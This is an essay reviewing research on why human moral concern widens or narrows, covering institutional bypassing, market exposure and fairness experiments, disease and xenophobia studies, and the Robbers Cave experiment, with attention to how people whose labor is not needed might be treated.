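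Wider concern is supposed to help end poverty and conflict, but people can widen their concern only once poverty and conflict have eased. In Sauer's example, life in a dense city can make people more liberal, but a large, prosperous city can grow only where people have already settled many of their conflicts.

This is a good objection to anyone who hopes to end a civil war by teaching compassion, but it supports the evoconservatives less than Sauer suggests. They advise reformers to give up the ideal, whereas Buchanan and Powell's theory implies that reformers should improve conditions first. Sauer himself says the circle can be broken if something other than inclusive attitudes can start the improvement.

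The argument also assumes that the people who exclude others live in harsh conditions themselves. A rich and secure minority already has the conditions for inclusion, even if the people it neglects live badly. If its members still don't care about those people, their own insecurity can't be the reason.

### Decent treatment without wide sympathy

Sauer suggests working with emotions that change more easily than sympathy. Much exclusion comes from disgust, as with the stigma against menstruating women in parts of India, and what disgusts people varies greatly between cultures. People can stop finding interracial marriage or homosexuality disgusting without becoming more altruistic. Sauer compares this to the shame that once forced European gentlemen to fight duels and Chinese families to bind their daughters' feet. Both customs lasted for centuries, then disappeared within about a generation.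 This approach could help people who are excluded because others find them repulsive, but it would do less for those who are merely ignored.

His more ambitious proposal is "institutional bypassing", designing rules that produce good treatment whatever people feel. He compares morality to knowledge. Human brains have barely changed in 10,000 years, yet people have flown to the moon, because they divided up the work and built institutions that store and test what they learn. In the same way, a market leads a baker to feed strangers even if he doesn't care about them, and an election gives a power-hungry politician a reason to serve the majority. Sauer, Blunden and colleagues (2021) give another example in *Moral progress*. Murder in Europe has fallen steeply since about 1450, and they report Buchanan and Powell's suggestion that this is largely because states became better at keeping the peace,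 rather than because people became less inclined to kill.

An enforceable entitlement would work in a similar way. If a country with a million taxpayers legally entitled 1,000 severely disabled people to care costing $50,000 each per year, the total would be $50 million, or $50 per taxpayer. A taxpayer who cares nothing for disabled strangers would give them nothing voluntarily. But if inspectors catch one evader in ten and fine those they catch $1,000, evasion costs him $100 on average, so he pays the $50. The inspectors don't need to care either, since they work for a salary. If the agency withholds the money, a claimant's guardian can sue. The thousandth claimant gets as much as the first, although most people's compassion would have faded long before.

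Persson and Savulescu agree that rich people would do more for the global poor if the law punished them for doing nothing, but they think people who care so little would never approve such a law.

However, voting for a tax takes less concern for others than giving the same amount to charity. A $50 donation provides $50 worth of care, but someone who casts the deciding vote for a tax that takes $50 from each of a million people, including her, secures $50 million worth. If we ignore any concern she has for the other taxpayers, she will vote for it as long as she values a dollar for a claimant at more than a millionth of a dollar for herself. If she were one of only ten people paying the whole bill, she would lose $5 million and would have to value a claimant's dollar at more than a tenth of her own. So the fewer people share the cost, the more each has to care, although a very rich payer might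 hardly notice the loss.

### Who keeps the institution going?

Markets and elections survive partly because the people who run them benefit. A baker who stops serving customers loses income, and a politician who ignores the majority may lose office. Early modern rulers presumably benefited from peace too, since subjects who are fighting each other are harder to tax. But every taxpayer who doesn't expect to need our imaginary entitlement would save $50 a year if it were abolished. If the people who can abolish it need nothing from those it protects, they have no selfish reason to keep it.

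Sauer's closest answer is that good institutions change the people who live under them. These institutions build trust, and societies accumulate what he calls "normative capital", including habits of punishing violations and rules that people have come to accept as their own. A generation that grew up with the entitlement might defend it even against its own interests. This is plausible, but it weakens the case for bypassing psychology, because if an institution survives through people's belief in it, the limits of human concern could still undermine it.

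Punishment might also keep officials following a rule that claimants be paid. Buchanan and Powell cite models by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson in which punishment can stabilize almost any norm, even norms that don't benefit the group. An official who stopped paying claimants would lose her job, so she keeps paying even if she would rather not. This threat deters individuals from breaking the rule on their own, but it wouldn't stop the people who control the courts and the police from agreeing to change it.

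More recent work is more optimistic about the overall direction of change. Sauer (2023), in *Moral Teleology*, argues that some mechanisms consistently push societies toward moral improvement when paired with the right institutions. In prosperous countries, some of that pressure comes from citizens with enough money, education and time to organize, who might lose much of this capacity if they lost their income. Sauer (2025), in *Trust the Process*, discusses the philosopher Rahel Jaeggi, who understands progress as learning from experience in a way that blocks certain kinds of regression. Such learning can keep a society from abandoning a safeguard by mistake, but it is less help against people who knowingly abolish one because they expect to profit.

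Elections may be the best protection for people with nothing to sell, because their votes count as much as anyone else's. But elections protect them only as long as soldiers and police obey whoever wins.

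## The view that trade with strangers widens moral concern

Some researchers who study cultural evolution think people came to treat strangers fairly because groups that did so profited from trade. A potter who cheats her neighbors soon loses their business, but travelers can't easily warn one another, so she could sell them cracked pots for years. If every potter in town does this, the travelers stop coming. A town whose potters feel that cheating anyone is wrong keeps its trade and grows richer. Other towns may then copy its customs or fall under its control, so the customs could spread widely over many generations without anyone planning it.

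Joseph Henrich and colleagues set out and tested this theory in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (2010). They contrast it with the idea that people are fair to strangers because instincts that evolved for dealing with relatives and friends misfire. If that were the whole explanation, fairness to strangers should not depend much on whether people live by trade.

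Impersonal prosociality is a willingness to be fair to, trust and cooperate with people one has no relationship with. A driver shows it when he tells a highway gas station cashier that she has undercharged him. It is narrower than inclusive morality, since someone can deal honestly with every customer and care nothing for people who never buy or sell. Market integration is how much people rely on buying and selling to live. Henrich and colleagues measured it as the percentage of its calories that a household buys rather than grows, hunts or catches.

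### Offers in fifteen societies

Henrich and colleagues ran their experiments with 2,148 people in 15 populations. The Hadza, who forage in Tanzania, bought none of their food. The Tsimane' of Bolivia bought 7 percent, the Gusii of Kenya 28 percent, and wage workers in Missouri and in Accra, Ghana, bought all of it. In a single round, players divided a sum worth a day's local wage with an anonymous partner.

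In the dictator game, the first player decides how to split a sum of money and the second has to take what he is given. In the ultimatum game, the second player can refuse, and he has to say which offers he would accept before he hears the first player's offer. Suppose the sum is $100 and he says he will accept $30 or more. If the first player offers $20, both get nothing. If she had offered $30, she would have kept $70.

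A generous offer in this game may come from self-interest. If the first player thinks an offer of $20 has a 55 percent chance of being accepted and an even split is sure to be accepted, the low offer is worth $44 to her on average and the even split $50. She should offer half even if she cares only about herself. The dictator game removes this reason to be generous, so it is the better guide to how people treat someone who can't retaliate.

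In the third-party punishment game, the second player can't refuse the first player's offer, but an observer can punish the first player. The observer starts with half as much money as the other two have to divide. An observer who starts with $50 can pay $10 to take $30 away from a stingy first player.

People in more market-integrated communities made higher offers in all three games. A community that bought 20 percentage points more of its food offered about 3.4 percentage points more of the money in the dictator game and about 2 points more in the other two. These estimates control for age, sex, education, income, wealth, household size and community size. Average dictator offers ranged from 26 percent of the money in the least generous society to 47 percent in the most generous. Market integration alone accounted for about half of the variation between societies, but all the variables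 together explained only about a tenth of the variation in what individuals gave.

The Au of New Guinea bought only 1 percent of their food but made fairly high offers. They had done the same in the project's first round, so Henrich and colleagues added the Sursurunga, another people from Papua New Guinea, and got a similar result. Markets are evidently not the only source of fairness toward anonymous people. *Economic man in cross-cultural perspective*, which reports the first round, also found that people were more generous where they benefited more from cooperating in everyday life.

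Henrich and colleagues also expected world religions to make people fairer to strangers, since belief in a god who punishes cheats could keep them honest. Muslims and Christians offered about 6 points more than others in the dictator game and 10 points more in the ultimatum game, but no more in the game with an observer. The differences disappeared once the analysis controlled for continent. Nearly nine in ten participants belonged to one of the two religions and the rest were concentrated in a few places, so the data can't show whether religion raised offers.

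Larger communities punished more but were not more generous. The most common response in a community of 50 was to accept any offer, while in one of 5,000 it was to punish any offer below an even split. The researchers argue that gossip deters cheating in a small village, but that people in a town have to be willing to punish, at their own expense, a cheat they may never meet again.

However, the anonymous recipient could have been the giver's neighbor, so the games show how people behave without a relationship to guide them. They may treat a known member of another group differently. Cash may also remind people of shopping and its rules, but this can't fully explain the results. When other researchers asked Tsimane' and Polish people to share money, food or small everyday objects with an unknown partner, the Tsimane' were less willing to share each of these.

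The more serious problem is that markets tend to arrive with police, clinics and roads. Henrich and colleagues controlled for wealth and education but not for how much danger people lived in. Their results could therefore fit the threat theory too, since people in market societies may be fairer because they are safer.

### Folklore, Greenland and Ethiopia

In *Market exposure and human morality*, Enke (2023) looked for the same pattern in the folktales of 943 preindustrial societies. He counted how many of 30 ideas connected with trade and money appeared in each society's tales. He measured universalism by comparing how often the tales touched on universal values, such as justice and tolerance, with how often they touched on group values, such as homeland and obedience. Societies one standard deviation higher on the market measure were 0.40 standard deviations higher on universalism. The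 market measure also predicted universalism when Enke compared only neighbors living less than 100 kilometers apart.

Universalist people might be more inclined to trade. Enke therefore used two factors that encouraged trade but probably didn't depend on people's values: how close they lived to old trade routes and how varied the surrounding landscape was, since herders and farmers have more to exchange than two groups of farmers. The estimates for universalism then more than tripled. This may be because the word counts are a noisy measure of trade, or because trade routes changed morality in other ways, such as by spreading Islam. Enke calls the causal evidence tentative and notes that his counts ignore context, so a tale that mocks a generous man scores the same as one that praises him.

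In *Market Participation and Moral Decision-Making*, Agneman and Chevrot-Bianco (2023) compared people within 13 villages in Greenland, where some people take part in the market economy and others live mainly by traditional subsistence. They gave 543 participants the chance to break rules at someone else's expense. Those in the market economy behaved better toward anonymous others and, according to Lund University, discriminated less between their own community and outsiders.

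People could treat insiders and outsiders more equally because they care more about outsiders or because they care less about insiders. The better behavior toward anonymous people suggests they care more about outsiders. But nobody assigned these villagers to their occupations, so people already at ease with strangers may be more likely to take paid work.

Markets that arose by historical accident in Ethiopia provide something closer to an experiment. In the late 1880s Menelik, the king of Shoa and later emperor, began a conquest that took in the homeland of the Arsi Oromo, herders who had no trading towns. He built military camps on high ground that was easy to defend. Markets grew up at the camps to supply soldiers' families, and stayed after the soldiers left. *Market Exposure, Civic Values, and Rules* (Rustagi 2024) compares members of the same clan who use the same market but live at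 different distances from it, from one to five hours' walk.

Rustagi had 720 people play a game in pairs. Each player had 6 birr and could put any amount into a common pot, which grew by half and was then divided equally. Each birr contributed returned 0.75 birr to the giver, so a selfish player would keep everything, but two players who contributed all their money would end with 9 birr each. Players said how much they would give for each amount their partner might give. Rustagi scored them by how closely their contributions followed their partner's, with 0 for someone who never gives and 1 for someone who always gives more when the partner does.

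The average score was 0.50, and it fell by 0.18 for each additional 1.1 hours' walk from the market. People farther away also spent about six fewer hours a month guarding their community's shared forest.

Rustagi attributes this to the livestock trade. A buyer can't easily tell whether a cow is healthy, and at a weekly fair with thousands of visitors he may never find the seller again. People who live far from the market mostly trade with neighbors, whose reputations they know. People near markets for goods that are easier to inspect were also more prosperous than those living farther off, but no more cooperative. So wealth and contact with the outside world don't seem to explain the result. The comparison also suggests that a market does little for trust if customers never need to trust anyone, which may be true of much modern shopping.

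The livestock trade seems to have produced a willingness to cooperate with people who cooperate back. Only 1.8 percent of the players gave everything regardless of what their partner gave. Someone with nothing to contribute would do badly with most of the others. People may be kinder to a partner who can't contribute than to one who won't, but the game doesn't distinguish between the two.

### When markets weaken restraint

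In an experiment by Armin Falk and Nora Szech (2013), participants could accept €10 and let a laboratory mouse die, or refuse the money and save it. About 46 percent took the money when they decided alone. When buyers and sellers bargained over a mouse's life in a market, about 76 percent of sellers agreed to let their mouse die for €10 or less.

Rustagi notes that Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir traced the difference to repeated play, since traders had many chances to give in and people deciding alone had only one. In 2023 Christoph Huber and colleagues ran 45 experimental designs by different research teams and found that competition made people behave slightly less morally on average, though the results varied a good deal between designs.

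The effect may depend on where people live. In *Markets and Morality*, Chen and Reinhart randomly assigned workers in several countries to different pay schemes. In poor countries, workers who competed for pay became more committed to the idea that some acts are wrong whatever good they do, especially when the acts affected outsiders. The more productive workers gave more to charity and the less productive gave less. In richer countries, competition weakened this commitment and had no clear effect on how people regarded outsiders.

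These findings are easier to reconcile if trade encourages fairness mainly between traders, who have a reason to be fair to each other. Johansson-Stenman, Kirchler and colleagues propose in *Mean markets or kind commerce?* that people who like to return favors may become more generous by trading, and their laboratory results broadly support this. But the mouse is not a party to the deal and can't return a favor. Trade could make people more honest with customers while doing nothing for those who only suffer its consequences, such as child laborers or farm animals. People whose labor nobody needed would often be in this second group.

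### Does culture do more than signal safety?

Buchanan and Powell cite the ultimatum results in support of their own theory. They also say that fair norms spread through cultural selection, so it is a little surprising that they resist cultural evolution as a general explanation.

Brownstein and Kelly (2019), in *Buchanan & Powell, 'The Evolution of Moral Progress'*, disagree with the threat theory about what culture does. In the threat theory, culture matters mainly by changing people's surroundings or their beliefs about those surroundings. Brownstein and Kelly think culture also evolves in its own right.

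The threat theory and the cultural view make different predictions about two hypothetical valleys that are now equally safe and prosperous. One has a 300-year-old custom of honest dealing with strangers, and the other was at war until 40 years ago. Under the threat theory, people who grew up in the second valley after the war should be roughly as inclusive as people in the first, apart from any surviving habits, whereas under the cultural view they may lack norms that took centuries to build. The cultural view also explains why larger communities punish more, which the threat theory does not obviously predict.

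Buchanan and Powell object that theories of cultural evolution are "inattentive to normative reflection" (quoted in Brownstein and Kelly). They think the greatest gains in inclusion came when people examined their own rules and saw they could not justify them. A habit of honesty that spread because it was profitable involves no such insight. Brownstein and Kelly answer that cultural evolutionists already have a place for reasoning, which they call guided variation. People deliberately invent new norms, and selection then affects which ones last. For example, an abolitionist could reach her view by argument, and cheap printing could then spread it. Brownstein and Kelly also see no reason why people must reason their way to a change for it to count as moral progress.

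Brownstein and Kelly are right that the two kinds of explanation are compatible. But as Buchanan and Powell point out, Britain adopted abolition despite the economic costs. A theory in which fair norms spread because they benefit their followers can't by itself explain a norm that cost its supporters money. Punishment, religion, admiration for those who uphold the norm, or moral argument might explain it.

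Brownstein and Kelly also suspect that global markets and other very large institutions have damaged the small communities people depend on for friendship and support. If so, trade could raise concern for strangers while lowering it for neighbors.

### Safety without exchange

The threat theory and the exchange theory usually make the same predictions, because people seldom trade with those who are attacking them. They differ over neighbors who pose no danger and have nothing to offer. If people care about outsiders because they trade with them, safety alone should not sustain that concern. Buchanan and Powell think sympathy and moral reasoning could take the place of trade.

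The Greenland study comes closest to a direct comparison. People in the same village face much the same dangers whether or not they take part in the market, so danger is unlikely to explain why those outside the market favored their fellow villagers. The Ethiopian results support the same conclusion, since prosperity without risky trade made no difference. This is good evidence that exchange has an effect beyond that of safety, but weaker evidence about what happens when exchange stops, because most of the people in these studies who traded little had never traded much.

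Losing trade with strangers would probably not eliminate moral concern for them. Even in the least generous society that Henrich and colleagues studied, the average player in the dictator game gave 26 percent of a day's wage to an anonymous person who could not refuse it. If the link between markets and offers were causal and worked in both directions, average offers would fall by about 17 percentage points in a society that went from buying all its food to buying none.

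People whose labor is no longer needed could still score high on this measure. A person who lives on a government payment and buys all her food counts as being as integrated into the market as a banker, even though she has nothing to sell. The measure also describes the giver's community, not what the recipient has to offer. The theory therefore allows that a rich minority could stay fair to strangers, including those it doesn't need, as long as its members regularly deal with people they don't know. If they came to trade only with a few familiar partners, they would have less use for norms of fairness toward strangers.

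### Do the norms outlast the trade?

A norm can outlive its original purpose if parents teach it and neighbors punish those who break it. The economist Saumitra Jha has studied a case in South Asia's medieval ports, where Muslims had advantages in shipping across the Indian Ocean and local Hindus had goods to send, so both groups gained from trading with each other. Europeans ended Muslim dominance of overseas trade in the early modern period. Yet some two centuries later, between 1850 and 1950, the old ports had only a fifth as many Hindu-Muslim riots as expected from the record of other towns. From 1950 to 1995, they had about half as many as expected.

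Tolerance long outlasted the trade that encouraged it, even if the advantage seems to have shrunk. Jha attributes this persistence to local institutions that had grown up to support exchange between the two groups. But Muslims in these towns had lost only an advantage in shipping. They had other ways to earn a living, and Hindus could still trade and work with them. A harder test is a minority that loses its usefulness altogether, as some did in medieval and early modern Europe.

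Rocking Our Priors' *What prevents Hindu-Muslim conflict*, an introduction to a podcast interview with Jha, lists three conditions for peaceful cooperation. The groups must supply different things, the stronger group must find it hard to seize or copy what the weaker one supplies, and the weaker group must be able to stop work or leave. If machines could do a population's work, the second condition would not be met, and threatening to stop work would give that population no leverage.

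Bad norms can persist, as good ones can. Buchanan and Powell call these persistent bad norms "cultural evolutionary hangovers" and think the American South's culture of honor changed partly because people from the North moved there. Nobody seems to have measured how fairly people in one community treated strangers before and after its trade collapsed, so we don't know how long impersonal prosociality would last without trade.

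Whether a norm lasts probably depends partly on what people lose by keeping it. A town that avoids riots saves lives and property on both sides, so its people have a reason to keep the peace even after the old shipping trade has gone. People who pay to support others with nothing to sell may have no such reason.

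## Whether disease makes people hostile to outsiders

In Buchanan and Powell's theory, infection is one of the four ancestral dangers that lead people to exclude outsiders. If they are right about infection, people should be less welcoming to foreigners in places where disease is common, and at the height of an epidemic.

The prediction about places comes from parasite-stress theory, which the biologists Corey Fincher and Randy Thornhill (2012) set out in *Parasite-stress promotes in-group assortative sociality*. Parasites and their hosts evolve locally in response to each other, so people's immune defenses work best against the strains around them. Differences between local strains can be very fine. Geneticists found at least 124 distinct strains of one human parasite, *Leishmania braziliensis*, in Peru and Bolivia. A visitor from the next valley may therefore carry a strain the locals can't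 fight off. He may also not know their rules about washing or preparing food, some of which prevent infection.

Fincher and Thornhill conclude that people benefit from staying near their birthplace, favoring their own group and avoiding strangers where disease is common, but that the trade, ideas and marriage partners strangers bring are worth the risk where it is rare. Like Buchanan and Powell, they think people evolved to adjust to local conditions.

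Individuals are thought to make this adjustment through the behavioral immune system, a set of psychological mechanisms that detect signs of infection and make people keep their distance, mainly through disgust. A passenger who changes seats when the man beside her starts coughing is using it. Many researchers think it gives frequent false alarms because a false alarm does less harm than a missed infection, the same reasoning Buchanan and Powell apply to distrust. If so, harmless features such as a birthmark or a foreign face might also trigger it.

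### Comparing nations

The early evidence for parasite-stress theory was mostly correlations across countries. *Parasite stress and pathogen avoidance relate to distinct dimensions of political ideology* (Tybur, Inbar and colleagues, 2016) cites an analysis in which disease levels correlated with collectivism, the tendency to put the group before the individual, at 0.73 across 52 nations and 0.63 across 70. A correlation of 0.73 means disease levels could statistically account for about half of the variation in collectivism between nations (0.73² = 0.53).

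These figures are very high for social science, but *Salience of infectious diseases did not increase xenophobia during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Fan, Tybur and Van Lange, 2024) reviews several reasons to distrust them. One is that nations are not independent cases. Sweden, Norway and Denmark have similar climates, religions and laws, partly because they share a history, so they should not count as three separate confirmations. A sample of 52 nations may contain far fewer than 52 independent pieces of evidence.

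Disease is also more common where people are poor and institutions are weak. Western European institutions took hold earlier in places with fewer parasites, and poor countries struggle to pay for clean water and clinics. A farmer whose government won't help him after a bad harvest has good reason to stay close to his relatives, however common parasites are. Fincher and Thornhill report that parasites still correlate with strong family ties and religiosity after controlling for economic development and political freedom. But present-day measures may not capture the effects of centuries of bad government.

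Even a sound correlation across nations would not show that the people who fear infection are the ones who distrust strangers, because a country could have many of both with little overlap between them.

*Are people more averse to microbe-sharing contact with ethnic outgroup members?* (Fan, Tybur and Jones, 2022) also describes a problem with the evolutionary argument. Suppose one man in a band of 30 refuses to go near outsiders while the other 29 trade with them. If a trader brings home an infection, he will probably catch it anyway, and he will have missed the benefits of trading. Avoiding strangers protects him only if nearly everyone in the band does the same. Because parasites adapt to the people they usually live in, a stranger's parasites may also be less infectious to him than his neighbor's.

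### Conformity or avoidance?

Tybur and colleagues tried to explain the link between disease and conservative attitudes. Disease might affect relations between groups by making people avoid outsiders. It might instead increase conformity within groups by making people stick to traditional rules, because some of those rules (about food, sex or which hand to eat with) protect against infection.

The researchers surveyed 11,501 people in 30 nations and measured two attitudes. Traditionalism is the belief that old-fashioned ways and values are best. People who hold it more strongly tend to dislike those who break local rules, such as atheists and drug users. Social dominance orientation is support for a hierarchy of groups, shown for example by agreeing that society should not push for group equality. People who score higher on it tend to dislike people of foreign origin, including immigrants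 who assimilate. Disease should be associated with social dominance orientation if it makes people avoid outsiders, and with traditionalism if it makes them conform.

Nations with more disease were more traditional on average (a correlation of 0.70), but a nation's disease level was almost unrelated to its average social dominance orientation, or support for group hierarchy (−0.06). Within nations, people who were more easily disgusted by signs of infection were slightly more traditional (0.10) and barely more supportive of group hierarchy (0.04).

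The 0.70 correlation is open to the same objections as the earlier ones, so it can't establish that disease causes conformity. The near-zero result is more informative, because poverty and shared history could easily have produced a correlation there too. Still, social dominance orientation measures avoidance only indirectly, since someone could avoid foreigners for fear of infection without wanting to rank above them.

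The survey also cast doubt on the supposed mechanism. Fincher and Thornhill expected people in places with more disease to be more easily disgusted, but Tybur and colleagues found no reliable difference. They also cite a study in rural Bangladesh, where people who had been ill more often as children were no more easily disgusted as adults. That finding is evidence against the developmental version of the theory, in which childhood conditions set how a person responds for life.

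Conformity can still be bad for outsiders, who are least likely to know the local rules. Buchanan and Powell count newcomers who ignore a group's norms as a danger in their own right. But a foreigner can learn to follow local rules even though he can't change where he comes from.

### Attitudes during the pandemic

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers could follow the same people as the danger of infection rose and fell. Fan, Tybur and Van Lange surveyed Dutch adults in May 2020, February 2021, October 2021 and June 2022, starting with 1,011 people and ending with 537. Average concern about disease was 5.00 on a 7-point scale in the first survey and 5.03 in the second. It then fell to 4.30 in the third and 3.91 in the fourth, as vaccines and earlier infections made serious illness less likely.

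Attitudes to immigrants did not change, although the study was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a difference as small as 0.08 standard deviations between the first survey and the last. People whose worries had eased the most did not become more welcoming than the others. However, people who were generally more disgusted by signs of infection were slightly more negative about immigrants throughout. This connection seems to come from lasting differences between people rather than from how much danger they are in.

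Fan and colleagues also asked what kind of immigrant people would welcome. Each participant read about a fictional man from one of 25 countries, and the researchers varied his background and attitudes at random. This table gives the average attitude toward immigrants like him, where 7 is the most positive:

| What participants read about him | Average attitude |
|---|---|
| Embraces Dutch norms | 5.29 |
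| Rejects Dutch norms | 3.92 |
| Wants to improve his neighborhood | 4.91 |
| Wants to acquire possessions for himself | 4.31 |
| Comes from a poor family | 4.65 |
| Comes from a wealthy family | 4.56 |

The researchers used family wealth to represent a male immigrant's ability to benefit others. Wealth made almost no difference, and the slight difference favored the poor man. An immigrant's willingness to contribute mattered much more, and his acceptance of local norms mattered most. This is mildly encouraging for people who have little to offer, though survey respondents give up nothing by approving of a poor immigrant.

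The researchers did not publicly commit to the study's hypotheses and analysis in advance, and they had no data from before the pandemic. If hostility had jumped in March 2020 and stayed high, they would have missed it. But they cite another Dutch study, which found that prejudice against immigrants was no higher in May 2020 than in 2017. A German study found no increase in stigma against people who looked Chinese, and an American one found no increase in xenophobia, though authoritarian attitudes rose with infections. These studies don't rule out an increase in attacks by a small number of people, which a survey of average attitudes would not detect.

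*Reductions in perceived COVID‐19 threat amid UK's mass public vaccination programme* (Meleady and Hodson, 2022) gives the threat theory a little more support. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and surveyed 912 white British adults in February 2021. They surveyed 738 of them again about two months later, by which time more than half of the country's adults had received a first vaccine dose. Average anxiety about COVID-19 fell from 57 to 51 on a 100-point scale. Participants also became willing to stand closer to an immigrant, and their comfort with contact such as shaking hands rose from 4.48 to 5.48 out of 7. Those whose anxiety fell most tended to change most, but the relationship was weak (correlations of 0.10 for distance and 0.15 for comfort).

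Prejudice did not fall. Scores on a scale of racist attitudes toward immigrants were 2.09 out of 5 before and 2.13 after. Meleady and Hodson didn't ask how close participants would stand to other white Britons, so we can't tell whether the participants had been avoiding immigrants in particular or everybody. Avoiding everybody seems at least as likely after a year of official advice to keep away from other people.

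### Do foreign faces set off the alarm?

Fan, Tybur and Jones tested directly whether people treat foreigners as a source of infection. They showed each of 1,533 Chinese and 1,371 British participants one face, either East Asian or white. Some faces were unaltered, some had a rash resembling shingles and some wore a mask. Participants rated how comfortable they would be with things like touching a handkerchief the person had used. The study was a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the plan before the researchers collected the data.

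The rash reduced comfort from 2.17 to 1.87 on a 7-point scale. Ethnicity had no detectable effect, even though participants in each country believed on average that disease was a bigger problem in the other country, and rated foreign faces as slightly more likely to be infectious. Willingness to touch the handkerchief was low overall, so scores had little room to fall, but the rash still lowered them.

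One of the best predictors of comfort was how much money participants expected the person to share with them in a game (a correlation of 0.24). How infectious the person seemed predicted comfort about as well (−0.22). People may accept some risk of infection from someone they expect to be generous, which fits the exchange theory at least as well as the threat theory.

The idea of false alarms has not done well either. In *The smoke-detector principle of pathogen avoidance*, van Leeuwen, Jaeger and colleagues (2025) asked 1,450 Americans to judge from photographs whether 14 people had a contagious disease. Half of the photographs showed people who had received an injection of a bacterial toxin that made them ill for a few hours. The researchers measured each participant's bias with a standard formula:

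c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

H is the proportion of sick people the participant calls sick, F is the proportion of healthy people she calls sick, and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A participant who calls 80 percent of sick people and 50 percent of healthy people sick has a c of −0.42, while one who calls 50 percent of sick people and 20 percent of healthy people sick has a c of +0.42. They are equally good at telling sick people from healthy people, but the first gives many more false alarms.

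If false alarms cause prejudice, people with a low c should be more prejudiced against those who look unusual. The researchers tested this for attitudes to people who were obese or elderly, were missing a limb, or had a facial birthmark. They found the expected relationship only for birthmarks, and it disappeared once they took into account how readily participants judged strangers to be criminals. For immigrants, the relationship appeared among women but not among men. The average c was 0.3, so participants leaned toward calling people healthy, whereas a smoke detector is set to err toward false alarms.

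A quiz carries no risk of infection, so people may be more cautious in real life. And if everyone had the same tendency to give false alarms, comparing individuals would not reveal it. But supporters of the idea have often used this tendency to explain individual prejudice, and van Leeuwen and colleagues found little sign of it.

### Evidence from 2026

*A meta-analysis of perceived infectability, germ aversion, disgust and outgroup perceptions* (Howard, Davis and Serviss, 2026) combined results from 74 sources. People who thought they caught illnesses easily did not have significantly worse views of outsiders. Germ aversion, or discomfort with things like other people's used belongings, had a stronger relationship with those views, and squeamish people seem to be somewhat more negative about outsiders. This matches the Dutch finding.

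The best recent evidence on the other side is *State-level pathogen prevalence is associated with fewer interracial marriages* (Freeman, Kusano and Schug, 2026), which compared the 50 American states. A state one standard deviation higher in disease had a rate of interracial marriage 0.75 standard deviations lower, after controls for its racial mix, its population density and whether it still banned interracial marriage in 1967, when the Supreme Court struck down such bans. In 16,732 online dating profiles, people in states with more disease were also more likely to say they wanted to date only people of their own race. This was true of both white and non-white daters, so a bias in favor of white people can't be the whole explanation.

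But the states with the most disease include Alabama and Louisiana, where slavery and segregation kept people apart for centuries. A control for marriage bans captures only a small part of that history, and the main models do not control for income. Freeman and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out other explanations and say their results are not evidence for or against short-term effects of disease.

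### What the threat theory loses

The pandemic counts most strongly against the facultative reading, in which adults respond to danger as it arises. Dutch adults lived with a deadly new disease and constant news about it for two years, but their attitudes to immigrants did not change with their fears. Disease might still act more slowly. Children might adjust to the disease around them, although the Bangladeshi study suggests otherwise. Or customs that keep strangers away might last longer in places with more disease, and people would then inherit those customs rather than respond to disease directly.

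However, the Dutch participants feared a virus, not immigrants. A decisive test would have to make people feel more threatened by the outsiders themselves. Fan, Tybur and Jones cite an experiment in which people who were easily disgusted felt more negative about immigrants from a place described as full of disease, but not about immigrants from an unspecified place. The massacres of Jews during the Black Death likewise followed accusations that Jews had caused the plague. Disease may make people hostile to a group mainly when someone blames that group for it.

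Buchanan and Powell could accept this, since they already think leaders can exploit fear. They could also drop infection from their list of dangers and keep attack, competition and the disruption of norms. But they could no longer assume that a danger triggers exclusion because it was common in the Pleistocene, so they would need separate evidence for each remaining danger.

These studies suggest that an epidemic among people whose labor nobody needed would not by itself make the rich hate them. The rich might keep further away from them, as they would from anyone who might be infectious. That could seriously harm people who relied on the rich for food or medical care.

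## Whether competition between groups causes prejudice

Competition for resources is another of Buchanan and Powell's ancestral dangers. People in the pandemic studies feared a virus, but in a competition the danger is the other group. If two villages share a well that is running dry, for example, any water one village draws leaves less for the other. Psychologists have staged competition between groups in experiments since 1949.

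Realistic conflict theory holds that groups become hostile when one can gain only if the other loses, and that hostility fades when both want something neither can get alone. The psychologist Muzafer Sherif, who worked on the theory with Carolyn Wood Sherif and others, called such a shared aim a superordinate goal. For instance, the two villages might make peace if digging a deeper well took workers from both.

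People can compete without being prejudiced. In Böhm and colleagues' formula, someone who puts no weight on outsiders' payoffs (γ = 0) will still try to beat them to a prize that only one side can win. Evidence for the theory therefore has to show that rivals come to dislike each other, or hurt each other when they gain nothing by it.

### Robbers Cave

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment that Sherif, Harvey and colleagues (1961) describe in *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation*. In 1954 they took 22 boys to a summer camp in Oklahoma's Robbers Cave State Park and posed as its staff. They chose white, Protestant, middle-class boys of about 11 who did not know one another, so that neither differences in background nor old grudges could explain a conflict.

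In the first stage, two groups of 11 hiked, swam and camped separately, initially without knowing about each other. Each group settled on its own leaders and favorite songs and made a flag. The groups named themselves the Rattlers and the Eagles. Two homesick Eagles went home before the second stage.

In the second stage, the groups competed in baseball, tug-of-war, tent pitching and other contests, with a trophy, medals and pocketknives for the winners. After the first games, the boys gave three cheers for the losers. Then the Eagles lost a tug-of-war and burned the Rattlers' flag, although this earned them no points in the tournament. The next morning, the researchers arranged for the Rattlers to finish breakfast first so that they would find the remains of their flag. The Rattlers burned the Eagles' flag in return, and staff had to stop the fistfights that followed.

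In the third stage, the researchers first tested whether contact alone would reduce the hostility. They brought the groups together seven times, for meals, films and firecrackers, without giving them any reason to cooperate. The groups sat apart, traded insults and threw mashed potatoes. Their hostility continued even though the tournament that had produced it was over.

The researchers then created problems that neither group seemed able to solve alone. They cut off the camp's drinking water and stuffed the faucet of the water tank with sacking. Thirsty boys from both groups took turns trying to clear it, but the groups still had another food fight at supper that evening. Next, each group paid $3.50 toward renting the film *Treasure Island*. When the truck meant to fetch lunch would not start, the boys pulled it together with their tug-of-war rope. On the way home, the Rattlers spent a $5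 prize on malted milks for everyone, although they knew it would have paid for everything they wanted for themselves.

This table compares the boys' answers after the tournament with their answers after the shared tasks:

| | Rattlers: after tournament | Rattlers: after shared tasks | Eagles: after tournament | Eagles: after shared tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of friends chosen from the other group | 6.4% | 36.4% | 7.5% | 23.2% |
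| Share of most disliked boys who were in the other group | 75% | 15% | 95% | 47.1% |
| Unfavorable ratings of the other group | 53% | 4.5% | 76.9% | 22.6% |

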